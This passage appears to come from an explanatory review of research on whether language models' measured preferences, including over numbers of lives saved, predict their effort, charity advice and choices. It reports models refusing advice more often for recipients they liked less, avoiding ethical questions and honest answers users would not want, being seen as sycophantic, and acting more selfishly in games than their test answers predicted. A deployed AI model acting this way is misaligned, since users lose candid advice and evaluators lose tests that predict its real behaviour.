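The experiment does not measure scope sensitivity, because the good causes did not differ in how many people they helped. It is still relevant because a cost-effectiveness estimate has the same structure as the giraffe question. To estimate lives saved per dollar, a model has to guess how many people a programme reaches, how many of them would otherwise have died and how often the treatment works. A model that favours the charity with the moving story could adjust those guesses until that charity comes out ahead, and its reasoning would still consist largely of calculations. One way to test whether the numbers determined the recommendation is to change them and see if the model recommends a different charity.

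### Working harder for a preferred outcome

People usually try harder for outcomes they strongly prefer. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the same is true of seven language models whose utilities they had fitted. They asked each model to write essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. They told the model that it was entering a competition and that, if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for one of the outcomes it had ranked. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which entry was better without knowing what had been at stake.

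The researchers ran 8,400 such comparisons. The judges produced no winner in more than half of them, and the percentages below exclude those ties.

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome at stake | Dispreferred outcome at stake | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Preferred outcome at stake | Help for a children's hospital at stake | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
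| Direct appeal for effort | Same prompt without the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" | Model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome at stake | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering the models an outcome they preferred made practically no difference to the quality of their essays. The models could do better, since a direct appeal for effort improved their work considerably, and the judges could detect better work. Neither a wider gap in utility between the two outcomes nor letting the models reason before writing helped. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

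No kind of preferred outcome improved the work, so the null result is not specific to numbers, although it looks like an extreme form of scope neglect. The paired outcomes could differ in who was saved as well as in how many, and one set consisted of political policies, which did not specify a number of lives saved. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the choices do not reflect desires that motivate a model.

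The models may also not have treated the stakes as real, since sponsors rarely cure a thousand people of a terminal illness in return for a good essay. A reader raised this problem in the comments on *do llms have desires*, a forum post that appears to describe the same experiment, and the reply was that making the stakes more prominent would reveal what the researchers wanted to see. The models did not ignore the sponsor altogether, because their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful. But developers train models to avoid contributing to harm, so the decline may be a partial refusal, which need not involve weighing outcomes.

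### Advice follows preferences more closely than effort does

By contrast, models' measured preferences closely match their advice about where to donate money. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models from two developers to choose between 72 possible recipients of donations, two at a time, and ranked the recipients by the models' choices. In separate prompts, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The rankings from preferences and from advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the amounts correlated with their preferences at 0.80 to 0.91. All five models refused more often to give advice that involved recipients they liked less.

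Preferences had much less effect on performance. The researchers told the models that correct answers to a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do slightly worse, and two showed no clear pattern. The model with the strongest positive effect answered about 64 more questions correctly, out of 9,427, for its most preferred recipients than for its least preferred. Preferences had no detectable effect on performance in harder tasks that required web searches or hacking, but the researchers ran too few of these to rule out a small effect.

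The close match between preferences and advice is partly to be expected, because asking which recipient a model prefers is almost the same as asking which one a user should support. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged models to follow their own preferences. Still, the match suggests that a questionnaire about numbers of lives could predict an assistant's advice on a similar question, even if it could not predict how well the assistant writes an essay.

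There is some evidence that models' preferences affect how hard they try. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues told models to send a small sum in bitcoin to a named recipient, using a payment tool that always failed, and counted how often they tried before giving up. Models tried more often for recipients they rated more highly, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This result may differ from that of the writing competition because the payment itself would have benefited the recipient, whereas the essay had nothing to do with the lives at stake. Preferences may affect what a model does when the preferred outcome is the subject of the task, but have little effect when it is only a prize for unrelated work.

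For weighing lives, a model's advice and allocation decisions matter more than how much effort it puts into a task. A recommendation to fund one programme over another directly changes how many people get help, whereas the quality of a translation does not. Most users would want a translation to be equally good whoever benefits, and a translator would be wrong to work carelessly because only one life depended on it. A model can therefore put the same effort into every task and still give full weight to every life.

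Effort does matter when a model has to divide it between tasks. Suppose an agent has one hour to divide between reports of contamination at two waterworks, one serving 500 people and the other 50,000. An agent that always takes reports in the order they arrive could do a lot of harm. None of these experiments tested such a choice, because each prompt gave the model a single task.

The evidence on advice has a similar gap, because Slama and colleagues varied who would receive the money but not how many people it would help. Their paired questions were also joint evaluations, which present the options together, and Marks and Vollberg's models rated sums of money almost proportionally in that format. High correlations on such questions can't show whether an assistant would give weight to numbers when a user asks about one charity. Asking models to divide a fixed sum between programmes is a promising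 way to test whether they weigh numbers, but shares proportional to the number of lives saved would be the wrong standard. A donor who wanted only to save as many lives as possible would give everything to the programme that saves the most lives per dollar, at least until it could no longer use the money well.

### Choices that cost the model something

Choices in a questionnaire have no consequences for the model that makes them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore object to Gu and colleagues' use of "revealed", since the people in the path of the car were hypothetical. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between two tasks or questions and then complete the one they chose. The models tended to choose the shorter version more often when a task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative.

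The study did not include choices about lives, but some of its results bear on advice about them. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that ask for an ethical judgment and questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. If two questions differed only in whether the honest answer was unwelcome, a typical model would pick the one with the unwelcome answer about one time in seven. A donor may not want to hear that a favourite charity helps 20 people with money that could help 2,000 elsewhere. If models also avoid such truths within their answers, an assistant could place a high value on the number of people helped and still leave out the comparison. Wang and colleagues measured only which questions the models chose to answer, so this remains a conjecture.

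Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared standard preference tests with games in which a model could gain at a partner's expense. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Part of their formula describes how a model values its own payoff X and its partner's payoff Y:

value of the payoffs = (1 − a)X + aY

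At a = 0 only the model's own payoff counts, and at a = 0.5 its own and its partner's payoffs count equally. If the model can give up one token so that its partner gains three, the value rises by 1 at a = 0.5, so the model should do it, but falls by 1 at a = 0, so it should refuse.

In the preference tests, where the three models mostly chose between fixed divisions of money, a was about 0.5 for each. It was close to zero in all three games, and the models earned more for themselves than their test answers had predicted. Estimates from one game still helped to predict choices in the others, which suggests that the models behaved consistently across the games but differently than in the tests.

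This result is a reason not to assume that a model that shows equal concern in a simple allocation will also show it in a richer setting. The warning may not apply to most advice about lives, because an assistant that compares two health programmes has no payoff of its own. A game with tokens may also encourage a model to play to win. The models largely followed explicit instructions about whose payoff to value. When the researchers described a character who cared only about others, the average estimate of a in the games was 0.93, compared with 0.05 for a character who cared only about itself. An organisation that wants a model to weigh lives in proportion to their number may therefore do better to tell it to than to rely on its default.

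### Triage, grants and aid

The most useful evidence would come from models that already help decide who receives care or money. A brief search of research papers found no test or record of how a language model's responses change with the number of people affected in triage, grant assessment, charity advice or aid allocation. Hospitals, foundations and aid agencies may have unpublished records of this kind.

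Such tests are increasingly needed because, according to *AllotNet* (2026), decisions about who receives humanitarian aid are moving into software as budgets shrink. The paper cites United Nations figures for 2026 that put 239 million people in need. The main plan would reach 135 million of them for $33 billion, and a reduced plan would reach 87 million for $23 billion. *AllotNet* tests a small statistical model of such decisions on an artificial population whose preferences the researchers had fixed in advance. The model is not a language model, and it offers no evidence about how one would weigh numbers of lives.

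The two plans also show why a simple count can mislead. The main plan costs about $244 per person and the reduced plan about $264. An assistant that looked only at people reached per dollar would rate the reduced plan slightly worse, but that plan might be better if it concentrates on people in greater danger. *AllotNet* warns that strict cost-effectiveness can imply that the most vulnerable are not worth helping. A fair test of scope sensitivity therefore has to vary the number of people while holding constant how badly off they are and how much the help would benefit each person.

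*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested how advice affected the amount people decided to donate to charity. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to a language model, £28.30 after talking to a human adviser and £30.40 with no advice, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The models gave more facts about the charity than the human advisers did, and were much more likely to explain their recommendations. People also found them more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with what the person already thought. The experiment did not vary the number of beneficiaries, so it can't show whether the models' advice depended on how many people a donation would help. People's first decisions strongly predicted their final ones, which suggests that advice that takes the number of beneficiaries into account may have little effect on donors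 who have already settled on an amount.

Grant assessment would suit a direct test. Researchers could give an assistant one application at a time, with the same budget and benefit per person, and change only whether the project would help 200 people or 20,000. They could ask for a recommended grant or a score with no maximum, and compare the resulting elasticity with the assistant's general statements about numbers. If a foundation agreed beforehand to distribute a small fund according to the answers, the choices would have real consequences for other people.

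An assistant could still give a flat response for either of two reasons. It might give little weight to additional people, or it might doubt that a project promising to help 20,000 of them could deliver. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, offer a way to separate the two. They ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then work out which costs and benefits would make that decision the best one given those probabilities. If an assistant gave the larger project a 90 percent chance of success and still scored it no higher than the small one, doubts about delivery could not explain the score.
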